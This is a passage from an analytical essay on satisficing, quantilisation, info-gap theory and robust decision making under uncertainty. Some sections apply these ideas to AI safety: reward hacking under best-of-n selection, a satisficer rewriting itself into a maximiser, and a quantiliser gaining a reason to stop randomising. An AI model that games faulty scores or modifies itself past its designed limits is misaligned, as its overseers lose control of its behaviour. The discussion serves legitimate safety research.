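1. If an option lies wholly within the top fraction, Q(a) = D(a)/q. An option on the cut-off gets less than this, and lower-ranked options get zero. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q.
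2. The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all options. Because no c(a) is negative, this is at most 1/q times the sum of D(a) × c(a), which is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution.

If one base plan in a million is disastrous, a 1% quantiliser has at most a one in 10,000 chance of choosing a disaster. This holds even if all the disastrous plans have very high estimates, in which case a maximiser might be certain to choose one. The designer does not have to know which plans are disastrous or how the errors are distributed.

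Taylor also showed that no rule with the same limit on harm has a higher expected estimate, because a quantiliser gives each option as much probability as the limit allows, starting with the highest-ranked. Best-of-n has the same kind of limit, with n in place of 1/q. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of best-of-n finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. With 100 draws, a one-in-a-million exploit turns up about one time in 10,000, which equals the limit for a 1% quantiliser. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the estimate of the chosen option averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean for the 1% quantiliser and 2.51 for the best of 100.

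The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and ordinary noise does much less harm than the bound allows. In the standard model, a randomly chosen project is overestimated by 0.40 on average if underestimates count as zero. The bound for a 10% quantiliser is ten times that, or 4.0, but the actual average is about 1.3.

### Choosing q

The foundation can apply the rule by using a base distribution that gives every project the same probability. The next table gives the approximate true value of the project it chooses from 1,000, first in the standard model and then when 5% of the studies are careless.

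| Rule | Standard model | 5% careless studies |
|---|---|---|
| Naive maximising | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Quantiliser, q = 1% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Quantiliser, q = 5% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Quantiliser, q = 10% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Quantiliser, q = 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 |

When some studies are careless, a 1% quantiliser does no better than a naive maximiser. It picks from the ten projects with the highest estimates, and most of those estimates come from careless studies. The bound doesn't limit the chance of picking a careless study here, because such studies make up 5% of the base distribution and 100 times 5% is more than 1. A 5% quantiliser does about as well as a satisficer with a threshold of 2, since about fifty projects qualify under either rule. As with that threshold, a designer who knew enough to choose q well could often correct the estimates instead.

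*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a related rule on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The rule draws 75 candidate actions at a time and chooses one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Without any selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8% of the time. Moderate preferences for high scores raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared when the preference was very weak. Unlike a quantiliser, the rule has no sharp cut-off, but someone still has to choose how strongly to favour high scores.

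### Where the guarantee can fail

The bound depends on how rare harmful actions are in the base distribution. If managers falsified records 5% of the time, a 10% quantiliser could do so half the time. Base probability also measures how common an option is rather than how safe it is. *MONA* (2025) makes this objection to a common training method that keeps an AI system close to its initial behaviour, because distance from that behaviour has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is. Similarly, a quantiliser could choose a harmful action that people often take, or one that is harmless for a person but dangerous for a much more capable machine.

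The guarantee also limits the probability of a disaster, not its size. If a disaster means a loss of a billion units and has a base probability of one in a million, the expected loss is 1,000 units under the base distribution and up to 100,000 under a 1% quantiliser. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the quantiliser gains in return.

Repetition weakens the guarantee further, and MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. If each choice carries a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent choices is 63%. People following the base distribution would have a 1% chance of disaster over the same number of choices, and an automated system may make far more choices than people do.

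The problem is worse when the choices form a single plan. If a 10% quantiliser chooses each of six steps separately, it can make a particular sequence 10^6 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A sequence with a base probability of one in a million could become certain, even if each step looks fairly ordinary. Applying the rule once to whole plans limits the increase to a factor of ten, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length.

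### Carey's analysis

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, dropped the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. He treated an option's true value as its estimate plus a hidden part that can be positive or negative, and assumed only that people's demonstrations of the task have an average hidden loss of at most k. He then compared the worst results that different rules could produce.

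If options can be worse than their estimates but never better, the quantiliser's expected true value is at least its expected estimate minus k/q. In the clinic example, k is 0.2, so a 10% quantiliser has an expected true value of at least 10.5 − 2, or 8.5. For a suitable q, no other rule has a better guarantee. Carey also shows that rules which pick the single option with the best combination of estimate and closeness to human behaviour have no such guarantee. When options form a continuous range, each has a base probability of zero, so the chosen option can have an unlimited hidden loss without affecting the demonstrations' average.

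The result changes if hidden benefits can be unlimited but hidden losses cannot. Suppose no plan for the clinic could be more than 20 points worse than its estimate. A maximiser would then be guaranteed at least 20 points (40 − 20), and a program that imitated the managers would be guaranteed 5.7. A 10% quantiliser would be guaranteed only −9.5 (10.5 − 20), because all the plans it uses might have the maximum loss while large benefits from posters kept the managers' average acceptable. Carey proves that in this case the best guarantee always comes from either maximising or imitation. If hidden benefits and losses can both be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

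Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from what he wanted:

- In Mountain Car, the aim was to reach the finish quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should have stayed up and moved forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, but Carey wanted the program to avoid a trick that keeps the ball bouncing between two bumpers.

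He had three sets of human demonstrations, numbering 901, 3,835 and 380, and trained small neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of each. For comparison, he trained one program to imitate all the demonstrations and another to maximise the score.

The maximisers got high scores but poor true results, and the quantilisers beat them in all three tasks. A 1% quantiliser also did substantially better than plain imitation in Hopper, but those with larger fractions hardly improved on imitation there, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Video Pinball was the only task in which the theory gave quantilisers a guarantee, and Carey notes that his networks only approximated the ideal rule. His experiments are good evidence against maximising a faulty score, but they give little reason to prefer a quantiliser to a program that copies people.

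### The objection from short descriptions

Another objection is that a quantiliser is really a maximiser that can use only plans with short descriptions. Suppose q is 2^−n, so that n is about 7 for a 1% quantiliser and about 20 for one with a q of one in a million. The argument compares the quantiliser with a maximiser whose plan must fit into about n bits:

1. If the base distribution favours short descriptions, the best n-bit plan has a base probability of roughly 2^−n. A quantiliser with a slightly smaller q must choose that plan or one with at least as high an estimate.
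2. A pseudo-random number generator can produce a long list of plans drawn from the base distribution. One of the first few times 2^n plans will almost certainly be in the top fraction q. Stating its position on the list takes about n bits, plus a fixed number to describe the generator. A maximiser with that many bits can therefore do as well as the quantiliser.

A critic who already thinks that limiting a machine's output would not make it safe can conclude that quantilising would not either.

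The argument shows that the two rules can reach similar estimates, but not that they lead to similar harms that the estimates miss. If a disastrous plan has a short description and the highest estimate, the limited maximiser chooses it every time. A quantiliser chooses it with at most 1/q times its probability under the base distribution, and that probability can be very low if the base distribution is drawn from human behaviour, however short the plan's description is. The fixed number of extra bits also matters, because 20 extra bits correspond to a q about a million times smaller. The argument is stronger against a quantiliser whose base distribution consists of random computer programs, since nobody has a good reason to think those are safe.

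### Satisficers and maximisers

A satisficing agent might turn itself into a maximiser. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that can rewrite itself and accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. A maximiser with the same utility function would get at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position. So if the agent can reach its threshold at all, it can do so by becoming a maximiser, which may be easier than working out a detailed plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers find a reliable way to forbid this change.

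The title is stronger than the argument supports. If the agent can reach its threshold either by becoming a maximiser or by remaining a satisficer, it has no reason to prefer one over the other. In his replies to readers, Armstrong agrees that an agent with several acceptable plans needs some way to break ties. Always choosing the least drastic acceptable plan could keep it from becoming a maximiser, but the designer would have to define "drastic" and add this rule to the threshold. Similarly, a foundation that will accept any project above a threshold has no reason to object to hiring a consultant who always recommends the project with the highest estimate.

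The argument also depends on applying the threshold to expected utility. A plan with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips has an expected output of 10 paperclips, so it passes a threshold of 9, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that gained no utility from paperclips beyond the ninth would reject this gamble. But Armstrong points out that an agent that maximises the expected value of a capped utility function is already a maximiser.

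One of his readers gave an example in which a satisficer does have a positive reason to become a maximiser. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to 9 and meets her threshold.

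If Sally chose a complete strategy before the toss, she could decide to refuse the 9, as a maximiser would, and still satisfice in other situations where several strategies were good enough. The difficulty arises because she applies the same threshold again after the toss, without allowing for the chance she had of getting only 8.

Quantilisers have a partial defence against Armstrong's argument. MIRI points out that a quantiliser will seldom build a maximiser if its base distribution gives that action a very low probability. If the base probability is one in a million, a 1% quantiliser would do it at most one time in 10,000. This defence is weaker in fields where people routinely delegate decisions to optimisation software. A quantiliser might also have a reason to stop randomising, since by its own estimates it would do better by always taking the top option. *Infrafunctions and Robust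 Optimization* claims to remove that reason by having the agent judge each plan by its worst case over a set of possibilities instead of by a single estimate. Randomising can then be the best policy by the agent's own standard.

Armstrong's 2017 paper *not all non maximisers become maximisers* suggests another design, an agent that wants its expected utility to lie between a lower and an upper bound. This agent has no general reason to become a maximiser, because a maximiser might exceed the upper bound. It could still become a maximiser of some other function, such as one that equals 1 when the result is in range and 0 otherwise. If it cannot rewrite itself, it may also prefer not to receive information that would lead it to act in a way that takes its expected utility out of range. Armstrong did not think the design was directly useful, but later researchers developed the two-sided target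 into a planning method.

### Passing a target from step to step

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents that try to keep expected results inside a target set, called an aspiration. The results can include several quantities. For example, a user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €10 in total. The agent never combines these quantities into a single score to maximise.

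The method assumes that the agent has a correct model of its environment, including the probability of each result of each action, and that it can never return to an earlier situation. With one quantity, such as money or paperclips, the agent works as follows:

1. It reasons backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach from each situation and after each action.
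2. In its current situation, it picks a candidate action freely. If the target range lies outside what that action can achieve, the agent shifts the range until it fits, and narrows it if necessary.
3. If the shifted range is too high, the agent finds a second action whose range is too low, or the reverse. It then chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back into the original target.
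4. Once it sees the result of its action, it sets a new target for the situation it is now in. The agent sets these new targets so that their average over all possible results, together with what it gains in this step, stays inside the action's target.

Suppose the agent's target is an expected total of 50. The candidate action can lead to anything from 60 to 90, so the agent gives it a target of 60. A second action can lead to anything from 10 to 40, so the agent gives it a target of 40. Choosing each with probability one half makes the average 50.

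Sally's game shows how the target changes after a chance event. Before the toss, she can reach any expected total from 8.5 to 9. Suppose she wants 8.8, which is 60% of the way from the lowest to the highest. If she loses, the only possible total is 8, so that becomes her target. If she wins, she can reach any expected total from 9 to 10, and her target becomes 9.6, again 60% of the way up. She meets it by refusing the 9 paperclips with probability 0.6. Her expected total before the toss is then the average of 8 and 9.6, which is 8.8. With an initial target of 9, she would refuse the 9 paperclips every time, without having to become a maximiser first.

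With several quantities, the possible results no longer form a simple range, and their exact shape can be too complicated to compute. Dima and colleagues replace it with a simpler shape inside it, a triangle for two quantities and a triangular pyramid for three. Each corner is the expected result of one fixed policy. They prove that suitable policies exist whenever the target is achievable, and that if an agent's starting target overlaps this shape, the agent can always find the probabilities it needs at the next step. Repeating this until the task ends ensures that the agent's expected total falls inside the original target. The time needed for each decision grows only as a power of the number of quantities, not exponentially.

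A user can also set a target of "at least this much", which makes the agent a satisficer at first. But when the agent narrows its target range at later steps, the upper end may fall below the highest achievable value. The agent then avoids maximising in some situations where an ordinary satisficer could maximise. Quantilising is not a special case of this method, though Dima and colleagues note that a modified version of the method could imitate quantilising when there is only one quantity.

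They have not proved how long it takes to find the fixed policies at the corners. In experiments with small random environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, and they conjecture that this is true more generally. They also report encouraging preliminary experiments, with one quantity, in which the agent learned these policies instead of calculating them from a known model.

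The method leaves the agent free to choose its candidate actions, and Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to make the agent safer. The agent could prefer actions close to a default behaviour, or avoid situations from which it could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against maximising any of these safety measures, since that might bring back the original problem. Instead, they suggest choosing at random with a preference for safer actions. They define the measures mathematically but do not test whether using them prevents harm.

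All the guarantees concern expected results according to the agent's model, so the true result can fall outside the target if the model overestimates an action. Aiming at a moderate figure can still help with careless studies. With 1,000 projects, the foundation gets about 1.5 on average by picking the one with the estimate closest to 2, compared with 0.4 for naive maximising. In the standard model, the same rule gets about 1.0, less than half of what maximising gets.

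A target for the average does not guarantee even that protection, because an agent can meet it by mixing extremes. It could reach an expected estimate of 2 by choosing with equal probability between projects with estimates of 5 and −1. With careless studies, the average true value of that gamble is about −0.3. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variance of the total low, which would discourage such gambles, but this is one of the additional criteria that their proofs do not cover.

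## Satisficing when no probabilities can be given

Nearly every rule so far has needed probabilities of some kind. A corrected maximiser needs a prior, a quantiliser needs a base distribution, and even the offset rule, which works without a prior, needs the distribution of the errors. Manski's searcher managed without probabilities, but she knew the lowest and highest payoffs she could get. Sometimes a decision-maker has none of this information, only an estimate for each option. She suspects the estimates are badly wrong but can't say by how much.

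Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for cases where no probabilities can be given. The "gap" is between what people know and what they would need to know to choose well. The theory recommends robust satisficing, which means setting a threshold and choosing the option that would still reach it despite the largest error in the estimates.

### Measuring robustness

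Suppose an option has an estimate of s and loses up to c for each unit of error. If the error is no larger than h units, the option is worth at least s − ch. It reaches a threshold r as long as s − ch ≥ r, so the largest error it can tolerate is

(s − r)/c

Ben-Haim calls this figure the option's robustness and sets it to zero if the estimate is below the threshold. The decision-maker compares how large the error could be before each option fails, so she doesn't need to know how large it really is.

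Plan A has an estimate of 10 and loses 4 per unit of error. Plan B has an estimate of 8 and loses 1.

| Threshold (r) | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 3 | B |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1 | B |
| 7.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | A |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The preferred plan changes at a threshold of 7⅓, where both plans can tolerate an error of two thirds of a unit. Below that threshold B is better because errors reduce its value less, and above it A is better because B's estimate is too close to the threshold. In the last row, someone who insists on the full 10 has no protection against even a tiny unfavourable error.

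Raising the threshold from 7 to 7.5 therefore reverses the decision, and the formula doesn't specify which threshold to use. Unless something outside the theory fixes the threshold, as the house seller's debt does, choosing B is no better justified than setting the threshold at 7.

The figures 4 and 1 matter just as much. If A lost only 2 per unit of error, its robustness at a threshold of 7 would be 1.5 and it would beat B. Anyone who uses these figures has already judged how wrong one estimate could be relative to the other.

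### Ben-Haim's answer to the optimiser's curse

Ben-Haim accepts that Smith and Winkler's correction removes the optimiser's curse, but asks where the decision-maker would get the probability distributions it needs. He proposes that she require less than the highest estimate and choose the most robust option.

In the standard model, this doesn't change which project the foundation funds. All ten estimates are equally noisy, so c is the same for every project and the project with the highest estimate is always the most robust choice. But the foundation now counts on r instead of the inflated estimate, so it will be disappointed less if it sets r low enough.

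Robust satisficing can improve the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. The foundation has studied five projects carefully and five roughly, with errors of standard deviation 0.5 and 2 respectively. If it uses these standard deviations as c and sets a threshold of 0, a rough estimate has to be four times as high as a careful one to be equally robust. The Bayesian correction requires the same ratio, because it multiplies rough estimates by 0.2 and careful ones by 0.8. The robust satisficer therefore almost always funds the same project as the corrected maximiser and gets the same 1.12 on average, without using a prior.

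That success depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 3, about 96% of the projects that pass were only roughly studied, and those projects are worth just 0.8 on average, about what naive maximising gets.

Ben-Haim also shows that robustness can serve as a proxy for the probability of success. Suppose that each option's true value is, on average, equal to its estimate, and that the errors have the same shape for every option and a spread proportional to c. The most robust option is then also the most likely to reach the threshold, and the decision-maker can identify it without knowing the shape or the actual spread. For example, if the errors of plans A and B are normal with standard deviations of 4 and 1, A has a 77% chance of reaching 7 and B has an 84% chance. A robust satisficer would choose B to have the best chance of getting enough, while a maximiser would still choose A, which is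 worth 2 more on average.

The optimiser's curse casts doubt on the condition that true values average out at the estimates. In the earlier example, two projects come from a group whose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. One has a careful estimate of 6, with an error of standard deviation 1, and the other has a rough estimate of 9, with an error of standard deviation 3. At a threshold of 5, the careful estimate has a robustness of 1 and the rough one 1.33, so a robust satisficer funds the roughly studied project. But that project has only a 9% chance of being worth 5 or more, while the carefully studied one has a 41% chance. With any threshold below 4.5, she would have correctly chosen the carefully studied project. Robustness is measured from the estimate, so an inflated estimate can inflate the robustness too.

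### Robust satisficing as a norm

Simon recommended satisficing because people's minds are limited. In *What Makes a Good Decision*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue that in many decisions even someone with unlimited computing power would lack the information needed to calculate expected utility, and that robust satisficing is then the correct standard of rational choice.

Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a school-leaver choosing a college. The usual advice is to score each college on everything that matters to her, weight the scores and add them up. But both the scores and the weights are guesses, since a seventeen-year-old who loves field biology may lose interest in it. Nobody can say how likely she is to get on with her roommate. They suggest that she ask which college would still be satisfactory if many of her guesses were wrong. In the example, Brown has three biologists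 in her field and Swarthmore has one, so Brown could lose a biologist and still suit her. Brown also has good programmes in music and molecular biology in case her interests change.

They describe retirement saving in the same way. Someone who needs $1 million should ask which investments will produce it under the widest range of conditions, which may not be the ones with the highest expected return. They suspect that false precision contributed to the financial crisis, when sellers presented bundles of risky mortgage debt as safe by assuming that defaults were uncorrelated, although nobody knew the correlations.

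A critic might say that robustness is another thing to value, so a maximiser could add it to her utility function. Schwartz and colleagues reply that the enlarged utility function would also rest on a model that might be wrong, and she could again ask how wrong it could be before her choice became unacceptable. They also deny that robustness is a disguised probability, because the student only counts how many biologists each college could lose and still be good enough.

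This count ignores how likely the departures are. If all three biologists at Brown were about to retire and the one at Swarthmore had just arrived, she should worry more about Brown because departures there are more likely. She could allow for this by giving departures at Brown a larger error scale, but that would itself be a judgement of likelihood. The example shows that she can rank colleges without stating any probabilities. It is less convincing as a reason to trust a ranking made without any judgement of likelihood.

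### Sniedovich's criticism

Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of info-gap theory, argues in *A Classical Decision Theoretic Perspective on Worst-Case Analysis* (2011) that its robustness model is a disguised form of maximin, the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose the decision-maker picks an error size h along with her option. She receives h if the option reaches the threshold under every error up to that size, and nothing otherwise. Maximin chooses the pair with the best guaranteed payoff, and that pair always contains the most robust option.

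More serious than the charge of unoriginality is the charge that info-gap theory tests options only near an estimate that its users admit is poor. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* equates robustness with the radius of stability, the size of the smallest disturbance that can make a system fail. *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, a page on Sniedovich's website, grants that this measure has worked well since at least the early 1960s for small disturbances around a known value. Sniedovich (2009) concludes that a local measure cannot deal properly with uncertainty when the estimate is poor and the true value could be almost anywhere.

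Suppose two plans depend on a future price that analysts estimate at 100 but that could be anything from 0 to 200. Plan C reaches the threshold only at prices from 98 to 102. Plan D reaches it at every price except those between 101 and 103. C is more robust because it still succeeds if the estimate is off by 2, while D can fail if the estimate is off by more than 1. Yet C succeeds in only 2% of the range and D in 99%. Choosing C makes sense if the price will almost certainly be close to 100, but not if 100 is a wild guess.

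Defenders of info-gap theory reply that the analysis isn't local, because it considers larger and larger errors without limit. They also say it isn't a worst-case analysis, because without a limit there is no worst case. Schwartz and colleagues similarly point out that minimax, another name for worst-case analysis, is unhelpful when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome might be.

The defenders' reply is right that the decision-maker doesn't have to set a limit in advance. But errors larger than the one at which a plan first fails don't count, so outcomes above 103 or below 98 don't affect the comparison of C and D. Plans A and B don't have this problem, because their guaranteed value falls steadily as the error grows and a plan that fails at one error also fails at every larger one. Their ranking still depends on the estimates of 10 and 8, however. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap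 decision theory* (2009) makes the complaint "garbage in, garbage out", and the reply doesn't answer it.

### Robust Decision Making

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed a method around 2000 that depends less on a single estimate. Robust Decision Making, or RDM, tests each policy on a large collection of possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, illustrate it with a study by Robalino and Lempert of whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology. The study had six steps:

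1. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model of an economy in which many different agents decide how much energy to use, and their decisions affect one another later.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They used data and theory to confine each uncertain figure to a plausible range. The elasticity of economic growth with respect to energy costs, for example, could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.1. There were far too many combinations to run, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest.
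4. They identified the five figures that mattered most to the decision, varied those and fixed the others at their averages. In each resulting scenario they calculated the regret of every policy.
5. They looked for policies with low regret across the scenarios, and for the conditions under which each policy did well.
6. They searched the full range of combinations for cases that would overturn their conclusions. Analysts who find such cases can add new policies or revise the scenarios and start again.

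Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy can beat a tax alone if people's preferences differ and either the new technologies bring increasing returns as they spread or people learn about them by adopting them. They still used probabilities, mapping which policy would be better for each pair of probabilities that someone might assign to severe climate damage and to an economy with these features. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large.

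In *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, Thorstad considers how the method could help set the height of the flood wall that has to protect London until 2100. A wall that is too low could let the Thames flood the city, and one that is too high would waste taxpayers' money. Climate models can't reliably predict local water levels that far ahead, but analysts could test different heights against many combinations of water level and urban development, then use the failures to design better walls.

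Thorstad defends RDM as a heuristic for institutions, which have the computing power it needs and must explain their decisions to others. On this view, RDM is a procedure for making decisions and doesn't define what makes them right. But RDM researchers also recommend a rule for the final choice, which is to prefer a policy with small regret across a wide range of plausible futures. They let decision-makers set how small the regret must be.

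### Whether robustness smuggles in probabilities

The argument for robustness starts from the fact that a policy with the highest expected value under a best-guess probability distribution may be disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad picture all the distributions compatible with the evidence as members of a committee. If a policy is acceptable whenever one member ranks it first, a single eccentric member can approve it. Ranking policies by the verdict of the most pessimistic member also gives one member too much power. A robust policy is one that a large part of the committee finds satisfactory.

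To say how large a part of a set of distributions is, someone has to give the distributions weights, and these look like probabilities. Suppose half the weight goes to distributions that put the chance of a flood at 10%, and half to distributions that put it at 30%. If these weights are probabilities, the decision-maker's overall chance of a flood is 20%, by an argument that goes back to Savage. She then has a single probability and could maximise expected value.

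Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the weights given to distributions in a set need not be probabilities. Weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the things they apply to is true, as exactly one face of a die comes up. Philosophers such as James Joyce hold that when the evidence is vague, no single distribution is correct to believe, and the whole set represents the right state of mind. We can then measure how much of the set favours a policy without assuming that one distribution is correct, just as we can count votes without assuming that one voter is right.

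They are unsure how many people this will persuade. RDM researchers often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that a correct distribution exists. The reply also fails for the usual form of RDM, which counts futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen. If every scenario has the same weight, the policy that is satisfactory in the most scenarios also maximises expected utility, provided that all scenarios are equally likely and that a satisfactory result is worth 1 and any other result 0. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who proposed an early robustness rule in 1972, acknowledged that their rule had this property.

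The same problem arises in comparing plans C and D. Anyone who prefers D because it succeeds over 99% of the price range is treating equal parts of the range as equally important, much as if all prices were equally likely. Info-gap theory avoids that assumption, but only by relying on the estimate of 100.

### Why not choose what is most often best?

Robustness doesn't require a threshold. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share of probability distributions. This is robust maximising, and Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should prefer robust satisficing to it.

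Mogensen and Thorstad draw their answer from voting theory. Starr's rule works like an ordinary election, in which each member of the committee votes for one favourite. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each member votes for every option it finds good enough. Suppose 60% of the committee favours a combined tax and subsidy and 40% favours a tax alone. The combined policy wins under Starr's rule. But if an analyst lists two versions of it, one with a larger subsidy, and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax wins with 40% against 30% for each version. Under approval voting, most members who approve of one version would presumably approve of the other, so listing both wouldn't make the tax win. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters a great deal for policy analysis, because an analyst can divide almost any policy into as many versions as she likes.

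The argument works only with a fixed threshold, which makes robust satisficing a form of what Hurka calls absolute-level satisficing. The regret threshold common in RDM is comparative, so adding a new option can disqualify an old one. If a tax is worth 50 in some scenario, the best policy is worth 58 and the permitted regret is 10, the tax passes with a regret of 8. Adding a policy worth 65 raises that regret to 15, so the tax fails although it is as good as before. RDM researchers like regret because it steers officials away from choices that would look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give that less weight, and add that regret is a poor way to recognise a catastrophe. If runaway warming had become unavoidable, even the best policy would end in catastrophe, yet its regret would be zero.

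They also consider the objection that a satisficer might choose a policy that is worse than another in every scenario, as long as both are robust enough. They respond by treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition for a rational choice and using other grounds, such as ruling out policies that are worse than another in every scenario, to decide among those that meet it.

They admit that the voting argument shows only that approval voting is better than choosing by first preferences, and that other voting methods that use no threshold might be better still. Counting approvals also ignores how far an option falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 50, a policy worth 51 under 60% of the distributions and −1,000 under the rest would beat a policy worth 51 under 55% of them and 49 under the rest. A decision-maker could add a second threshold to exclude disasters, but she would then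 have to justify both.

### Evidence from forecasting

Nobody can yet check whether robust satisficing leads to better long-term policies, because the results lie decades ahead. Researchers have tested simple threshold rules on forecasts with known outcomes, and Artinger and colleagues review this work. They conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk, when the decision-maker knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities and doesn't have to search for options. Under uncertainty, or when the best option is too hard to compute, they find that it can be highly effective. These are some of the strongest results they report:

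| Task | Simple rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging early-stage business ventures | Count the good and bad features and compare each count with a cut-off | 83% correct, against 79% for a linear model |
| Predicting whether a purchase or other event will recur (60 datasets) | Expect it to recur if the last one was recent enough | The best single method, ahead of logistic regression and random forests |
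| Judging which of two options scores higher, for example on house price (20 datasets) | Use only the most reliable clue that separates them | More accurate than multiple regression on new cases |
| Identifying banks at risk of default | Check up to three financial ratios in a fixed order | More accurate than a standard statistical (logit) model |

In the 20 datasets, regression fit the data used to build it more closely than the simple rule did, but was less accurate on new cases. The bank rule, developed for the Bank of England, flags any bank with a leverage ratio below 4.1%, however healthy its other ratios are. It performed even better when experts chose the ratios and their order and a statistical method set the cut-offs.

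Artinger and colleagues explain such results by splitting the average squared error of a forecast into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is the error that would remain if the forecaster averaged her model's predictions over many samples of data. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. A simple rule usually has more bias and less variance than a flexible model. Suppose that, with n past cases to learn from, a simple rule has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 10/n, while a flexible model has no bias and a variance of 60/n. Leaving out the noise, the simple rule's error with 20 cases is 1.5 and the flexible model's is 3. The errors are equal at 50 cases, and at 200 the simple rule's is 1.05 and the flexible model's is 0.3.

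This fits a study of 63 datasets in which the advantage of simple rules disappeared as the samples grew. It also explains the conclusion about risk, since someone who already knows the probabilities has nothing to estimate, so a simple rule can only add bias. In some cases it adds none. For example, if a linear model gives three yes-or-no clues weights of 4, 2 and 1, the most important clue on which two options differ always determines which scores higher, so a rule that stops at that clue makes the same choice as the full model.

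The tests are good evidence for using simple forecasts when data are scarce, but weaker evidence for settling for less than the best. Someone who uses a single clue to compare two houses still picks the one she predicts will be worth more, and a maximiser could use the same forecast. Dividing money equally among 25 assets beats a standard optimising model unless the model has about 250 years of data, but Artinger and colleagues don't count the equal split as satisficing because it involves neither a threshold nor a search.

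The tests also don't reproduce the deepest kind of uncertainty, in which unforeseen things happen. They mostly involve predicting new cases from old ones of the same kind, and Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation from bias and variance assumes a stable population. Some of the studies, including the one with 60 datasets, are their own work.

Two other studies in the review come closer to satisficing in Simon's sense. In one, nearly all the used-car dealers started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold, using shorter intervals where there was more competition. This suggests the dealers had adapted the rule to their markets, though it doesn't show that they earned more than they would have with another rule. In the other, Witt's 1986 market simulation, firms that maximised expected profit competed with firms that set prices using an aspiration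 level and firms that learned by simple reinforcement. Which rule survived depended strongly on the starting conditions, and maximising did not dominate.
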